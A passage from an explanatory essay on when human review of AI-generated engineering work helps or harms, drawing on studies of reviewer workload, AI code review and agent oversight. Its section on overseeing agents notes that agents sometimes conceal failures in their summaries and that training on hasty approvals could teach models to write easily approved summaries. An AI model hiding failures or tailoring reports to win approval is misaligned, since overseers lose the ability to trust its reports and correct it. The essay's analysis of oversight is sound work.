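A missed error therefore need only be about twice as harmful as a wrong correction for this review to be worthwhile. In safety work, it may be thousands of times more harmful if the wrong correction only makes a pipe wall thicker than necessary. But an engineer who changes an unusual but accurate pressure limit to a familiar, higher one creates the same kind of danger as an error by the tool. The two mistakes are then equally harmful, so this review does more harm than good.

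The most practical way to improve the balance is to reduce *f* by requiring reviewers to have a source for any figure they change, as authors must for any figure they write. If this rule cut wrong changes from 1% to 0.1%, the reviewer in the example would spoil about 10 outputs instead of 99, and the total would fall from 100 errors to about 60.

The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Every output is simply right or wrong.
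- *d* and *f* stay the same when *e* changes.
- Nobody upstream becomes careless because a reviewer will follow.
- The reviewer's time costs nothing.

The second assumption fails in at least one field, face recognition. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that even untrained people significantly reduced false matches from commercial software, which is good evidence that review can work. But at the strictest setting, where the software made fewer false matches, people caught them less than half as often as at lower settings, presumably because the remaining ones were the most convincing.

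Suppose the same happened with an engineering tool: its error rate fell from 4% to 1% and the reviewer's catch rate fell from 50% to 25%, while *f* stayed at 1%. Before the improvement, review would be worthwhile even if a missed error did only half as much harm as a wrong correction. Afterwards, a missed error would have to do four times as much harm as a wrong correction for review to be worthwhile.

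Few studies measure both how often reviewers catch errors (*d*) and anything like how often they wrongly change correct output (*f*). In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. If every such dispute had led to a wrong change, review would have reduced errors only for a tool that was wrong more than about 18% of the time. The true *f* may be much lower, because disputing a correct rating does harm only if the reviewer then changes it. An engineering team can measure its own *f* by counting how often reviewers wrongly change correct figures in a test document. To show that *f* is below 1%, the team would need about 300 correct figures with no wrong changes.

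*Counting the Bandages* (2026) accounts for the time that review takes. In its test, an AI model reviewed another model's drafts. Each lookup took three minutes, and each error that escaped review lost ten hours. A full check of nine lookups took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average once more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes / 600 minutes). If an escaped error lost 1,000 hours instead, a full check would save time once the error rate exceeded 0.045%.

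The model was given both the prices and the error rate. It nearly always checked everything or nothing, and switched close to the break-even point. People may behave differently, but a reviewer who assumes a missed error means an hour's rework, when it could mean an unplanned reactor shutdown, has a seemingly rational reason to stop checking far too early.

### What happened when developers' output doubled?

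A team can satisfy the condition above and still fail if drafts arrive faster than anyone can read them. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there over 28 months. The study counted pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product.

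| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310. People reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89, and commented on about 65, up from 39. Although the reviewers were doing more work, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

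He and colleagues did not find a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and fixes soon after a change were no more common than expected. They warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They are also cautious about how much of the growth AI caused, and their stricter estimate is about 1.5 times per developer. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

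Trying this is often less risky in software, because a company can withdraw a bad change within minutes of noticing it. A wrong limit in a safety analysis, however, may go unnoticed for years while it affects other calculations. The AI reviewers that filled the gap at this company may also miss errors made by the AI that wrote the code, since different models often make the same mistakes.

At the software company, the number of merged changes showed the success but not that changes were getting less review. A chief engineer who sets a target for the number of drafts should therefore also set one for how many receive a full review. The paper by He and colleagues recommends deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and tracking the work that people no longer see.

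Open-source projects show a similar but less certain pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. A second person reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may explain it. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% before such agents were common to below 30%. Since their rate was already low, the agents probably don't fully explain it.

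### Can an organisation hire enough reviewers?

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the limit with a short formula. Review works only while:

number of items × time each one needs ≤ reviewers' available time

Beyond that point, reviewers skip items or rush them, and more errors get through. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

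If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Slowing the growth has a larger effect, so Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review.

This paper is theoretical, and its formula is not based on measured values. It also concerns institutions that anyone can send documents to, such as patent offices. An engineering company decides how many drafts its staff produce, so it can keep the number within what its reviewers can handle. A nuclear regulator cannot simply tell developers to write less, so if AI lets ten of them each write an application in a month, the regulator may receive all ten at once.

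### Overseeing an agent

An AI agent carries out many steps by itself. If asked to update a plant's documents after a pump replacement, it might search the records, edit forty procedures, run a calculation and send the result to a colleague. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the usual safeguard of asking a person to approve each step undermines the oversight it is meant to provide.

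Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" when a person reviews an AI agent's steps. The reviewer has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, tool results and explanations faster than anyone can read them. After many harmless requests, reviewers approve the next one without much thought, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also practise the underlying work less, so they become worse at recognising a bad step.

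They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a supplier trains its model on users' approvals, and hasty approvals teach the model to write summaries that are easy to approve. An engineering company should therefore ask the supplier whether it trains on approvals. The company should also compare an agent's summary with the log of the agent's actions, because agents sometimes conceal failures.

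The paper contains no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from programmers' accounts and studies of simpler AI tools. Some people expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That difference is real, but nobody has yet studied how a year of overseeing agents affects engineers' judgement.

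The proposed remedies suit engineering because they resemble existing practice. An organisation can specify which actions the agent may never take alone, and let it complete a sensible unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. For the pump replacement, the agent could read controlled documents but write only to a working copy. An engineer would review each group of related procedures at one hold point, instead of answering 200 pop-up requests. A second hold point would come before anything entered the official record.

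An engineer who misses a bad edit in the working copy has another chance to catch it. If the agent could issue documents directly, maintenance staff might act on the edit before the engineer catches it.

### Which safeguard suits which task?

Tan's framework already uses different kinds of checks for different parts of a job. The comparison below lists the main alternatives alongside the conditions in which human review is weak.

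| Safeguard | Best suited to | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | A rule that software can test exactly | Compare every valve number in a draft with the plant's register | It cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote |
| Sampling | Many similar outputs with minor consequences | Read 100 of the 1,000 training documents that a tool has sorted by subject | Errors outside the sample remain |
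| Smaller batches | Work that needs judgement but arrives in unreadable amounts | Review the procedures for one cooling system at a time | Conflicts between batches |
| Limits on the tool | Agents that can change records or send instructions | Give the agent no permission to issue a document | The content may still be wrong |
| No AI | Serious consequences and no practical way to find an error | Engineers judge an unfamiliar failure from the original evidence | Ordinary human error |

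With a deterministic check, *d* does not fall when errors become rare. If the rule is right, *f* is close to zero and the check reduces errors no matter how good the tool is. A rule that is too strict can still reject sound work, and engineers who see many false alarms may start to override it.

Sampling is less likely to catch an error in any one document, but it gives managers a more reliable estimate of the error rate than hurriedly reading everything. The organisation should decide beforehand what error rate would make it stop using the tool, because that decision is harder once people depend on it.

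Splitting a 208-page draft into ten parts lets the reviewer compare each part with a manageable number of sources and reject one part without delaying the rest. It does not reduce the total reading, so smaller batches help only if the reviewer has time for all ten. Someone must then check the parts against each other, because two parts can each be correct alone but assume different river temperatures.

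Leaving AI out of the drafting is sensible when a proper check would take as long as the work itself, as it can with a summary of inspection reports. The engineer may as well read the reports and write the summary, then have the AI search the reports for anything missed. A poor search then wastes some time, but the engineer has still read every report.

### What automatic checks cannot decide

All of these alternatives still require human judgement. Someone has to decide what the software should check, and Tan points out that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether an output satisfies a requirement. A program can settle such a disagreement only if people first agree on a rule, and that rule may leave out the point they disagreed about.

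A pump made from a new alloy may pass a test based on past failures because none of those failures involved the alloy. An engineer who knows how the alloy behaves in salt water can ask a question that is not in the test. An LLM might usefully suggest the same question, but someone still has to judge whether it matters for this pump.

Whether a risk is acceptable isn't only a technical question. A calculation may estimate that an accident will happen once in 100,000 years. A more accurate estimate wouldn't settle whether people living near the plant should have to accept that risk or how much money the owner should spend to reduce it, because those questions depend on values and on who has the authority to decide.

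The need for judgement is a good reason not to automate a whole decision, but a weaker reason to review every output, because a particular reviewer may lack the time, knowledge or evidence to exercise that judgement. Green's objection would still apply to an engineer who has to accept a risk based on a document nobody could read properly by the deadline.

Engineers can exercise much of their judgement before the AI produces any drafts. They can spend a day deciding what a check must test, which actions an agent may take and which work should stay manual, instead of spending ten minutes on each of fifty finished drafts. But engineers who only write rules may gradually lose touch with the work the rules are for, and become less likely to notice that the river is getting warmer or that a repair has made an old assumption false. An organisation that automates most of its checks therefore has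 a stronger reason to keep doing some complete reviews by hand, even where the software would probably have found the same errors.
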